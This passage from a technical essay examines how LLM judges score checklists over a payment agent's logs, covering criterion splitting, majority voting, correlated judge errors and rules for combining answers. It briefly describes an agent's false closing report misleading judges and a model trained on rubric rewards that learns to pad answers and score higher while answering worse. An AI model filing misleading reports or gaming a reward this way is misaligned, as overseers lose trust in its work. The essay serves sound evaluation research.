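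In one experiment, GPT-4o split texts of one to nine sentences into varying numbers of claims, and the verdicts were scored by F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. For one-sentence texts, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no larger than the number of sentences. A checklist writer might likewise stop splitting once each question covers one requirement.

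Stronger models may gain less from splitting a judgment. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but cost two to four times as much, and today's models are far better than GPT-4. However, those claims were short, and the result may not hold for a log of several dozen pages. A checklist applied to a fixed log also avoids a separate search for each question, unless the designer gives each question its own excerpt. Each excerpt must then contain the evidence its question needs. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved accuracy only when each sub-claim came with evidence selected for it, and could reduce accuracy when all sub-claims shared the same evidence.

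The errors that Hu and colleagues found in the splits are a good checklist for proofreading sub-questions. Some splits omitted information or the logical relation between two statements, some were ambiguous, some broke simple facts into redundant pieces, and some changed the meaning. For example, one passage said that a fighter jet's success would depend on its performance in combat. One method turned this into "one factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out what it is a factor in, and another method dropped the sentence. When a model reviewed the splits for these errors and rewrote them, balanced accuracy on one set of ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% for the method that had split most finely. Some splitters make fewer errors. *VetScore* (2026), on veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 splits, and correcting them hardly changed the average score.

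### Splitting and filtering in rounds

A designer can split only the criteria that turn out to be too coarse, instead of choosing the level of detail in advance. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls its version recursive rubric decomposition. A model generates yes/no criteria from a task and eight sample responses. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones. Filters then remove any new criterion that contradicts an existing one or shares about 70% of its meaning, along with criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which time the average list has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

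With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on 350 hard pairs of responses was 55.6% without criteria. It fell to 42.9% with criteria that GPT-4o had written from the task alone, rose to 66.8% when GPT-4o had seen sample responses before writing them, and reached 70.0% after the rounds of splitting and filtering. Adjusting the weights for overlap added another three points. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing GPT-4o sample responses. Some of it may have come from the answers they contained, because half of the samples were from a second strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-4o supplied all of them, accuracy after splitting was only 57.4%.

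The method can also split a judgment into too many criteria. One task in the paper is to write a sales email that is as short as possible. The seven initial criteria include a limit of 100 words. The final list has 30 criteria, including ones that require an analogy, a case study, exact dollar amounts and a description of the technology used, and the word limit has become a vague criterion about concise language. An email that met the other criteria could hardly be short, even though brevity was the customer's main request.

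A safety evaluator should change two parts of the procedure. Shen and colleagues warn that the filter based on a weak and a strong model can fail where people prefer caution or a refusal, and recommend switching it off in those cases. The rule for deciding what to split is also wrong for rare violations, because nearly every log should pass a criterion such as "no bank details went to outsiders", and the method would treat this as a sign that the criterion is too coarse. Filters that delete such criteria have the same problem. For *Prosa*, a benchmark of Portuguese conversations, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) removed 34.9% of 12,920 model-written criteria, including any that all 16 tested models passed. That makes sense for ranking chatbots, but in a safety evaluation it would remove checks for rare violations.

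### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose the payment company starts with the criterion "The agent handled the suppliers' bank details responsibly". Two reviewers could easily disagree about what that requires. Four narrower questions would be easier to answer, but each has a cost:

| Sub-question | What the rewrite loses |
|---|---|
| Did every message containing bank details go to the supplier concerned or to the payment system? | It fails a legitimate message to the company's auditor. |
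| Did the agent open only the records of suppliers with an invoice due? | It fails an agent that opened a second record to tell apart two suppliers with the same name. |
| Did the agent keep bank details out of shared files? | It passes an agent that typed them into a public web form. |
| Before changing a stored account number, did the agent ask a contact already on file? | It passes an agent that asked, got an unclear reply and made the change anyway. |

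The word "responsibly" allowed for exceptions and covered cases that nobody had thought of. It also let a reviewer distinguish an agent that misdirected one email and reported it at once from one that hid the same mistake. All four questions have the same answers for both agents. The designer can write exceptions into the questions, such as "unless company policy allows it", but the judge must then interpret the policy, and some of the original vagueness returns.

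### Looking for gaps

The prompts in *From Structure to Validity* call for sub-questions that are each necessary and that together cover the original criterion. A reader can test whether a sub-question is necessary by looking at it alone, but has to check the whole list to see whether anything is missing. A list of clear, verifiable and necessary sub-questions can still omit one that the safety judgment depends on.

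One remedy is to keep the vague criterion as an extra question and read the logs that pass every specific check but fail this one. Mahmoud and colleagues found the weakness in their rubrics with a similar comparison. If the extra question catches half of the uncovered violations, it lowers the floor in the earlier example from 10% to 5%. It will probably have a higher false-alarm rate than the specific questions, so the company may prefer to use it to find new questions and leave it out of the all-must-pass rule.

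The designer can also list events instead of possible harms. The evaluator goes through every action in the log that affected something outside the agent and asks whether the task required each one. An email to a stranger then needs an explanation even if nobody had thought to ask about email. This applies Zhang's result, which was about splitting the reference, to the agent's conduct. Listing events requires many more judgments per log, and each one could raise a false alarm.

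Finally, two people can write lists separately and compare them. The annotators for RubricBench worked in pairs without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer then kept only the criteria each pair agreed on. The criteria that only one person wrote are more useful for finding gaps. If one person lists ten ways to fail, the other lists eight, and five appear on both lists, they have found 13 between them. Biologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and their formula gives $10\times8/5=16$ ways in total, so about three are still missing. The true number missing is probably higher if the two people are colleagues with the same training, because they will tend to overlook the same things.

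## Answering the sub-questions: shared errors and repeated judging

Even with a complete and clearly worded list of sub-questions, the verdict's accuracy depends on how often the judge answers correctly. One remedy for wrong answers is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. This works very well if the judges make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones.

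### Voting on each answer

Suppose three judges answer every question on the payment checklist. If each errs with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err, which has probability

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3 = 3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3.$$

With independent votes, the false-alarm rate per check falls from 5% to 0.7%, so the ten-check rule flags 7% of safe logs instead of 40%. The miss rate per check falls from 10% to 2.8%, so the rule clears 2.6% of logs with one violation instead of 6.3%. Telling a judge to be stricter or more lenient usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas independent votes reduce both. If 1% of logs are unsafe, about 12% of flagged logs would be unsafe, up from 2.3%.

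The judges have to vote on each check, not on the final verdict. A single judge who completes the whole checklist flags 40% of safe logs. If three judges each complete it and the company takes the majority verdict, it still flags 35% of them.

Voting also doesn't fix a coverage gap. If no question covers the violation, the rule clears the log 93% of the time with voting, compared with 60% with a single judge, because voting reduces the accidental failures that would otherwise stop it.

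### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for repetition. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would almost certainly fail within the first 1% of the moves.

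Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate model call, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For every move, they collected answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of any other. If each call is right with probability $p>0.5$, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the correct answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

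If a judge is right with probability $p$, each extra vote in the required lead $k$ multiplies the odds of a wrong result by $(1-p)/p$, which is 1/19 when $p$ is 95%. The error rate per step therefore falls exponentially as $k$ rises. To keep the total error rate constant over $s$ steps, the error rate per step only has to fall in proportion to $1/s$, so $k$ grows as $\ln s$ and the total number of calls as $s\ln s$.

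If a judge is right 95% of the time, repeating each check until one answer leads by two votes keeps the chance of any error below 5% over ten checks. A lead of six does the same over a million checks, while the average number of answers per check rises only from 2.2 to 6.7. On the payment checklist, a lead of two would reduce false alarms to 2.7% of safe logs, with about 22 answers per log. A three-judge majority uses 30 answers per log and flags 7% of safe logs.

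Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. They completed the puzzle without a wrong move, but the errors in individual votes weren't fully independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and more moves than expected had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers, instead of trying to repair them, removed some of these double errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. A safety evaluator can easily discard a judge's very long or badly formatted answers too, and ask again.

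The rest of the method is harder to copy. Every prompt contained the strategy and the complete position, which together determined exactly one correct move. But a judge deciding whether an agent stayed within what the user authorized has to interpret the user's words. Meyerson and colleagues could also measure $p$ on a random sample of moves because they knew the right answers. The payment company would need people to label logs first.

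The moves were also about equally difficult, whereas some violations are much harder to notice than others. If judges miss one kind of violation 60% of the time, a majority vote of three misses it 65% of the time, and requiring a lead of three votes raises this to 77%. An average miss rate of 10% can include such cases. For example, a judge that always catches nine kinds of violation and never catches a tenth can have a 10% miss rate, and no number of votes will lower it.

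Finally, a payment log may contain text meant to mislead the model, unlike a Towers of Hanoi prompt. If the log includes a false closing report, every judge that relies on it will make the same mistake.

### When judges make the same mistakes

If three judges always err together, the majority is wrong exactly as often as one of them, and the checklist still flags 40% of safe logs. For cases in between, suppose that on a certain share of questions all three give the same answer, as if two had copied the other, and that they err independently on the rest. That share is then the correlation between their errors:

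| Correlation between the judges' errors | False-alarm rate per check | Safe logs flagged | Logs with one violation cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.7% | 7% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 15% | 3.7% |
| 0.56 | 3.1% | 27% | 5.1% |
| 1 (always together) | 5% | 40% | 6.3% |

The value 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors coincided 7.7 times as often as they would if they were independent. The majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the average model.

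Hossain and colleagues also express this as an effective number of judges. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The three frontier models count as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller models two styles of prompt, had a correlation of 0.21 and count as 3.5. The formula describes how precisely the average of the votes estimates something, but it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

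A majority vote can even be less accurate than the individual judges. If three judges are each wrong 5% of the time, and exactly two of them are wrong whenever any of them is, the majority is wrong 7.5% of the time. Something similar may have happened on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human preferences collected for safety training, where the three frontier models averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%. However, a difference this small on 300 pairs could be chance.

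Using judges from different companies seems to do little to reduce shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, but small models are wrong more often. The mixed panel scored lower than the three frontier models on the general pairs (91.5% vs. 93.3%) but higher on the safety pairs (71.3% vs. 68%).

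The pattern also appears in other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to a checklist of yes/no questions, because each question has only one wrong answer and two judges who are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure for a checklist is how often both judges are wrong about the same question.

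Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of shared mistakes that corrects for the agreement two accurate models would have anyway. For yes/no answers it can take the simple form

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both judges are right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if they erred independently. Two judges who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, κ is 0.47. That looks like a modest amount of extra agreement, but it means both are wrong on 2.5% of questions, ten times the rate under independence.

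Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after adjusting for the models' accuracy. If a company's payment agent and judge run on similar models, whatever led the agent to misread an instruction may therefore also lead the judge to approve the result.

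A judge of a different design can still make the same errors as a language model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They used 5,003 pairs, each a piece of work and a criterion, from benchmarks with human labels. They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven benchmarks, 84 in total. Of the language models' 252 verdicts on these pairs, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that answer to other work with the same criterion and human label.

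This is a small sample of extreme cases, and some of the "errors" are debatable. Where several people had rated the work, they disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the repeat rate was 9 to 34 percentage points higher than it would be if errors were independent, depending on the benchmark. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the repeat rate was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%. On yes/no criteria for medical answers, which are closer to a safety checklist, the language models repeated 44.4% of its confident errors, against an expected 24.8%.

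Because the judges share these errors, a vote corrects few of them. A panel's median verdict did not reliably beat the panel's most accurate member in any of Rao and Callison-Burch's conditions, which included more reasoning and more expensive models. Before paying for three judges, a designer can test whether a vote would help by having them all answer questions with known answers. The questions that at least two judges get wrong are exactly the ones a majority vote would get wrong.

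### A consistent judge can be wrong

Measuring how often a judge agrees with itself is much easier than measuring how often it is right, because it requires no labels. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) collected three verdicts on each pair of response and criterion. In one sample, two verdicts on the same pair agreed 94.6% to 95.2% of the time, depending on the dataset. In a larger sample, only 1.27% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their pair.

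That last figure limits how much repeated judging can help. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of three changes only 1.27% of the answers, so it can lower the error rate by at most 1.27 percentage points. Another judge, in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), disagreed with trained annotators on 4.6% of 3,864 rubric items, close to the 5% assumed for the payment checklist. If a judge had both rates, the majority of three would still be wrong at least 3.4% of the time, while the formula for independent errors gives 0.6%.

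Rao and Callison-Burch ran the judge Jev five times on a set of graded chemistry answers. Jev changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of pairs, but it disagreed with the human labels on 19%. The Decider was right 75% to 80% of the time on yes/no criteria, and it gave the same verdict every time on each pair they repeated, so asking it again would not have corrected its errors.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly removes errors caused by randomness in how it generates its answer, but not errors caused by how it reads the question or the log. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt to vary the errors more. For the payment checklist, varying the evidence would probably be better still. For example, one judge could work only from the tool results, without the agent's closing report.

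Agreement between different judges has the same weakness. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, five judges were each consistent over three repetitions, yet 16% of the criteria were contested between them. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to reduce such disagreement among five judges from three companies by rewriting the criteria that caused the most of it. On a set of news summaries, this raised Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between judges, by 0.069, while rewriting the same number of other criteria had almost no effect. But the judges came no closer to the expert ratings. The estimated change in their correlation with the experts was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). The new wording apparently led the judges to share an interpretation that was no closer to the experts' own.

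### Requiring every judge to agree

A cautious company might clear a check only if all three judges pass it. With independent errors, this is the same as asking 30 questions under the all-must-pass rule:

| Rule for each check | Safe logs flagged | Logs with one violation cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 6.3% |
| Majority of three | 7% | 2.6% |
| Pass only if all three pass it | 79% | 0.03% |
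| Fail only if all three fail it | 0.1% | 27% |

Sending every disagreement to a human reviewer takes at least as much work as failing the check, because 79% of safe logs would produce at least one disagreement across the ten checks.

Some evaluators also use unanimity to decide which criteria to keep, on the theory that a criterion on which judges disagree must be badly written. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, show how many good criteria this discards. They examine a filter that keeps a criterion only if all $K$ judges agree about it on the outputs of all $M$ systems under test. On one output, the judges agree if they are all right or all wrong. If each has an independent error rate of ε, the criterion survives with probability

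$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)^K+\varepsilon^K\right]^M.$$

With three judges, ten systems and an error rate of 5%, the filter keeps only 21% of criteria, even if every one is clear and useful. An earlier benchmark of financial reports that used this filter kept 25.5%, which corresponds to an error rate of about 4.5%. At that rate, the filter would keep 6.5% of criteria with 20 systems and 0.4% with 40, because more systems give the judges more chances to make an error, even when the criteria are just as good.

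The prediction for 40 systems is probably too low. Chen, Sun and colleagues tested 843 criteria and found that the share surviving fell from 80% with one system to 27% with ten and 25% with twelve. The decline slowed because criteria differ in difficulty, and the ones that survive many systems are mostly easy. The 4.5% also measures disagreement, so it leaves out errors that all three judges share. A criterion that they all misunderstand in the same way still passes the unanimity test.

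A gentler filter scores each criterion by how often the judges are unanimous. If they all agree on $a$ of $m$ outputs, the score is $(a+1)/(m+2)$, and the filter keeps the criterion if the score is at least 0.8. With ten outputs, a criterion needs at least nine unanimous ones to stay, since nine give a score of 0.83 and eight give only 0.75. On a set of legal tasks, the filter raised agreement between the judges' majority and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

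Part of any such gain may come from removing difficult questions. On two kinds of financial task, even the gentler filter discarded more than half the criteria. That is tolerable for ranking systems, but a safety checklist without its contested questions fails to cover the areas where judgment is hardest. A designer could instead keep these questions on the list and use the score to find which ones need rewriting or a human judge.

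### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

The main argument for asking each question in a separate call, rather than all in one prompt, is the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion influences the ratings on others. Psychologists have documented it in human raters since 1920, and researchers have found related effects in language models. A judge that has just confirmed nine careful payments may judge the tenth more leniently.

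Halo effects make errors on different checks occur together, which is dangerous when the errors are misses. Asking each question in a separate call should therefore help most with logs that contain several violations, because an impression formed on one question can't carry over to the next. It helps less when the log itself is misleading, because each call reads the same text.

Han and Kim cite a study of essay scoring and instruction following by Huynh and colleagues (2026), in which separate calls tended to improve agreement with human graders and more complex rubrics reduced it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their three language models with one criterion per call and with the whole rubric at once, and their main conclusions were the same. The models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors with separate calls and 96.8% with the whole rubric, so separate calls did little to stop different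 models from making the same errors. Showing the whole rubric cost about 45% less with the OpenAI and Google models and 18% less with DeepSeek's.

The graded work in most of those tests was at most 1,114 words long. When a log runs to several dozen pages, almost all the cost comes from reading it. Ten questions and three judges require 30 readings if each question has its own call, but three if each judge answers all ten questions in one call. Many providers charge less for processed text that is reused between calls, which reduces the difference in cost.

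Some questions also depend on each other. A judge that sees only the question about confirming the account may notice an unauthorized payment and have nowhere to record it, or may wrongly fail the account check because of it. Putting related questions in the same call avoids this and still separates them from the rest. In the payment case, one call could cover authorization and account confirmation, and another could compare the closing report with the tool results. The company should compare these arrangements by their verdicts on complete logs with known violations, including logs with more than one violation.

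## Combining the answers: strict, weighted and learned rules

Two evaluators who get the same answers to the same ten questions can still reach different verdicts if they combine the answers differently. Suppose the payment agent pays one supplier without the user's authorization and does everything else correctly. The judge gives a probability that the log meets each requirement, with 0.2 for authorization and 0.9 for each of the other nine. If 0.5 or more counts as a pass, the log passes nine of the ten checks.

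A second log also passes nine checks, but its one failure is a payment reference that the agent forgot to include. The company wants to flag the first log and clear the second. It considers five rules:

| Rule for clearing a log | Unauthorized payment | Missing reference | Safe logs flagged | Logs with one serious violation cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten checks pass | unsafe | unsafe | 40% | 6.3% |
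| The weakest answer is at least 0.5 | unsafe | unsafe | 40% | 6.3% |
| At least nine of ten pass | safe | safe | 8.6% | 66% |
| The weighted score is at least 0.8 | safe | safe | 6.1% | 66% |
| The four serious checks pass, and at least four of the other six | unsafe | safe | 19% | 8.6% |

The four serious checks cover authorization, account and amount, permitted tools, and the closing report. They count double in the weighted score, so the first log scores 12/14, or 0.86. The percentages assume independent errors at the same rates as before (α = 5%, β = 10%), and "safe" there means the log meets all ten requirements.

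The weakest-answer rule always gives the same verdict as the all-must-pass rule if both use the same threshold, since the lowest answer is at least 0.5 exactly when every answer is. But the weakest-answer rule also produces a score, so the company can rank the flagged logs, or raise the threshold to 0.7 to catch more violations, without rewriting any questions.

Clearing a log if it passes at least nine of ten checks removes most false alarms, but a log with one real violation usually fails only one check, so this rule still clears it. The rule works better when questions overlap, because one violation should then cause more than one check to fail. If a violation should cause two of the ten checks to fail, the rule clears only 13% of such logs.

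Only the last rule gives the company the verdicts it wants on both logs. It is strict about a few questions and lenient about the rest, so the company must decide in advance which failures it will never accept.

### How a weighted sum hides a serious failure

Let $w_i$ be the weight of check $i$, $W$ the total weight, and $t$ the score a log needs. A log that fails only check $i$ scores $1-w_i/W$, so the rule flags it only if

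$$\frac{w_i}{W} > 1-t.$$

With a threshold of 0.8, a check can flag a log by itself only if it has more than 20% of the total weight, and at most four checks can have that much. The company could give its four serious checks a weight of 7 each and leave the other six at 1. Each serious check would then have 20.6% of the weight, but a log that failed all six other checks would score 0.82 and pass. If the company later added a fifth serious check, no set of weights would let each of the five flag a log by itself at this threshold. For each of ten checks to be able to do so, the threshold must be above 0.9, and the weighted sum then gives the same verdicts as the all-must-pass rule.

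Training a model on a weighted sum makes this worse, because the model learns which points are easiest to earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained on medical questions, with a reward equal to the weighted share of criteria its answers met. Its score on detailed medical criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by clinicians to check whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that question, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

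The reward favoured naming items without analysing them even before any training. In edited answers to 300 clinical cases, naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the same criteria, with unchanged wording, were grouped so that a group counted only if all its criteria held, naming an item this way lowered the reward by 0.3 points. Training with these groups recovered a third of the lost appropriateness.

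In earlier work, Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to what the criteria left out. The grouping experiment shows that the combination rule also matters, though two thirds of the loss remained. Grouping barely changed the 0.8-point penalty for deleting the key advice, so the improvement seems to come mainly from no longer rewarding padding. A fuller version of the method added a failure clause to each group, naming something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. This version raised appropriateness to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

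Weights can also mislead when the answers are probabilities. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equally weighted criteria contribute unequally if the judge's scores separate good from bad cases by different amounts. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 or 0.1 on a clear question but 0.6 or 0.4 on a vague one. With equal weights, the vague question has a quarter of the clear question's influence. Converting the answers to yes or no removes this imbalance but discards the judge's uncertainty.

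### How sensitive a rule is to wrong answers

The comparison so far has relied on particular error rates and on independent errors. A rule's sensitivity, ρ, measures how badly errors can affect its verdict, even when they are not independent. If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors coincide, and ρ is the smallest number for which this holds. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to define a stable argument.

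The formal definition, which Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, take from the theory of Boolean functions, is called fractional block sensitivity. Take a rule and a set of $q$ correct answers. A sensitive block $B$ is a set of answers that changes the verdict if all of them are reversed. Give each such block a weight $w_B \ge 0$, so that the blocks containing any one answer have a total weight of at most 1. Then ρ is the largest possible total weight:

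$$\rho=\max \sum_B w_B \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{B\ni i} w_B\le 1 \ \text{ for every answer } i.$$

This matches the description in terms of errors if $\varepsilon w_B$ is the probability that the answers in block $B$ all go wrong together. The constraint then keeps each answer's error rate at or below ε, and the verdict changes with probability $\varepsilon\sum_B w_B$. This probability is highest when the total weight is largest, which gives ρε (or 1, if ρε exceeds 1).

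**All must pass, and all $q$ answers are "yes".** Reversing any one answer changes the verdict, so each answer is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each block a weight of 1 makes the total $q$. The total can't be larger, because every block contains at least one of the $q$ answers, and the weights of the blocks containing any given answer can add up to at most 1. So $\rho=q$.

**When every sub-question must pass and at least one answer is "no"**, the verdict changes only if every "no" becomes "yes" and every "yes" stays as it is. The only block that does this is the set of all the "no" answers. Its weight can be at most 1, so $\rho=1$.

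**A majority decides, and two thirds of the answers are "yes".** With 12 answers, eight are "yes". Reversing two of them produces a tie, which we count as a failure. There are 28 pairs among the eight, and each answer belongs to seven of them. Giving each pair a weight of 1/7 uses up the allowance of each "yes" answer and makes the total 4. No other weighting gives a higher total, because every sensitive block contains at least two of the eight "yes" answers, so the total is at most 8/2. The same argument works for any large number of answers. Changing the verdict means reversing a sixth of all the answers, which is a quarter of the "yes" answers, so $\rho=4$.

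The two values for the all-must-pass rule explain why, as stated earlier, ten checks can multiply the false-alarm rate by ten but can't miss a violation more often than a single check does. A strict rule is therefore vulnerable to compounding errors when the correct verdict is "safe", but not when it is "unsafe". It suits a company that can investigate many false alarms, but is much less suitable if each one stops a payment run.

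A majority can be fragile too. If 50 of 99 answers are "yes", reversing any one of them changes the verdict, so ρ is 50. In general, if $m$ answers are "yes" and the rule requires $k$, then

$$\rho=\frac{m}{m-k+1}.$$

Requiring nine passes out of ten gives $\rho=5$ on a log that meets all ten requirements, half the value for the strict rule. But a low $\rho$ means only that wrong answers have little effect on the verdict. On the log with an unauthorized payment, this rule gives the wrong verdict even when all ten answers are correct.

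The rule also affects how close errors come to the worst case. Under the strict rule, independent errors come close to it. A majority vote over 99 answers, 66 of them "yes", would almost never change its verdict if each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, although the limit with $\rho=4$ is 20%. A majority's sensitivity therefore matters mainly when errors are shared.

### When the answers have answers of their own

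An evaluator may split each sub-question again, so that every answer comes from another set of answers. If the lowest answers are wrong with probability at most ε, those one level up are wrong with probability at most ρε, the next with probability at most ρ²ε, and so on. After $d$ levels, the error rate of the verdict is at most

$$\rho^d\varepsilon.$$

Li and colleagues prove that this factor can't be improved in general. If every rule in the tree has sensitivity at least ρ and the lowest questions are all different, the whole tree has sensitivity at least $\rho^d$.

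| Rule at each of three levels | Lowest answers | Worst-case factor | Error rate per answer that keeps the verdict's error at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must pass, and all should | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005% |
| Majority of 99, with two thirds in favour | 970,299 | 64 | 0.08% |

The majority tree has nearly a thousand times as many answers as the strict tree, but tolerates an error rate about 16 times as high. The strict tree's factor of 1,000 is its number of answers, because a single wrong answer can make the verdict wrong. If one of the lowest-level requirements really is violated, the factor for the whole strict tree is 1.

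Sensitivity also determines how hard it is to audit a verdict. If all ten checks passed but the log is unsafe because the judge missed one violation, someone who rechecks one answer at random has a 1 in 10 chance of finding the error. If someone says that two thirds of the answers support a claim, but the majority is really against it, at least a quarter of the supposed "yes" answers must be wrong, so rechecking one of them at random finds an error at least 1 time in 4. In general, an auditor who chooses the sampling probabilities well has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding an error, which is why some debate protocols require arguments with a low ρ.

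### Voting on the questions or on the verdict

With several judges, the company also has to decide when to combine their opinions. It can take a majority on each question and apply the rule to the results, or let each judge reach a verdict and take a majority of those. The two procedures can disagree even when every judge reasons correctly from their own answers:

| | Were the payments authorized? | Were the accounts confirmed? | Verdict |
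|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | safe |
| Judge B | yes | no | unsafe |
| Judge C | no | yes | unsafe |
| Majority | yes | yes | unsafe |

Both questions pass by two votes to one, so a majority vote on each question clears the log. A majority vote on the overall verdict flags it, also by two to one. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox because courts with several judges face the same choice.

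More judges don't necessarily remove the conflict. *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (Christian List, 2005) gives the conditions under which the probability of a conflict approaches 1 or 0 as the group grows. Suppose a checklist has 14 questions and each judge answers each one correctly 95% of the time, independently. A large panel that votes on each question will almost certainly get all 14 right. But a single judge passes a safe log on all 14 questions only 49% of the time. Because each judge is more likely than not to reach the wrong verdict on a safe log, adding judges makes a panel that votes on the verdict more likely to flag it, and a large panel almost certainly will.

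In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compared two ways for a committee to decide on tenure when a candidate must be good enough at both teaching and research. Members can vote on each question separately or vote directly on tenure. Voting on each question is always at least as likely to reach the right decision for the right reasons. If only the decision matters, it is still usually better, but voting directly on tenure can be more accurate when there are few voters, when they aren't very reliable and when few candidates deserve tenure.

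For example, take three voters and candidates who each have an independent 50% chance of meeting each requirement. If the voters are right 90% of the time on each question, voting on the questions gives the right decision 97.2% of the time, against 96.5% for voting on the verdict. If they are right only 60% of the time, the figures are 71% and 73%. Both are worse than refusing everyone tenure, which would be right 75% of the time. Voting on the verdict does better in the second case because it rejects more candidates, and most of them don't qualify. Safety evaluators usually have fairly reliable judges and mostly safe logs, which favours voting on the questions.

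However, voting on the verdict is better whenever judges can tell that a log is unsafe more reliably than they can tell which requirement it violates. Suppose all three judges notice that something is wrong with a payment, but one records it under authorization, another under account confirmation and the third under the closing report. Every question passes by at least two votes to one, so voting on the questions clears a log that all three judges consider unsafe. The company could look for such cases by comparing the results of the two votes. But with three independent judges and ten questions, the results would conflict on 28% of safe logs, so a person could review only a sample.

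Splitting the questions further can change the result again. Suppose a payment is authorized if either the user approved it or a standing order covers it. One judge finds an approval, another finds a standing order, and the third finds neither. If the judges vote on each possibility separately, they reject both by two to one, but if they vote on whether the payment was authorized, they accept it by two to one. Bovens and Rabinowicz call voting on the premises unstable for this reason. The company should therefore decide which level to vote on before it sees any answers.

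### Letting the judge weigh the answers

A designer can also give the judge all the criteria and ask for one overall score instead of writing a formula. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this "implicit" combination with an explicit weighted sum. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In the explicit version, a judge assessed each criterion separately, and the labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. In the implicit version, the judge saw all the criteria and labels and rated the response from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues then used the scores to train a model.

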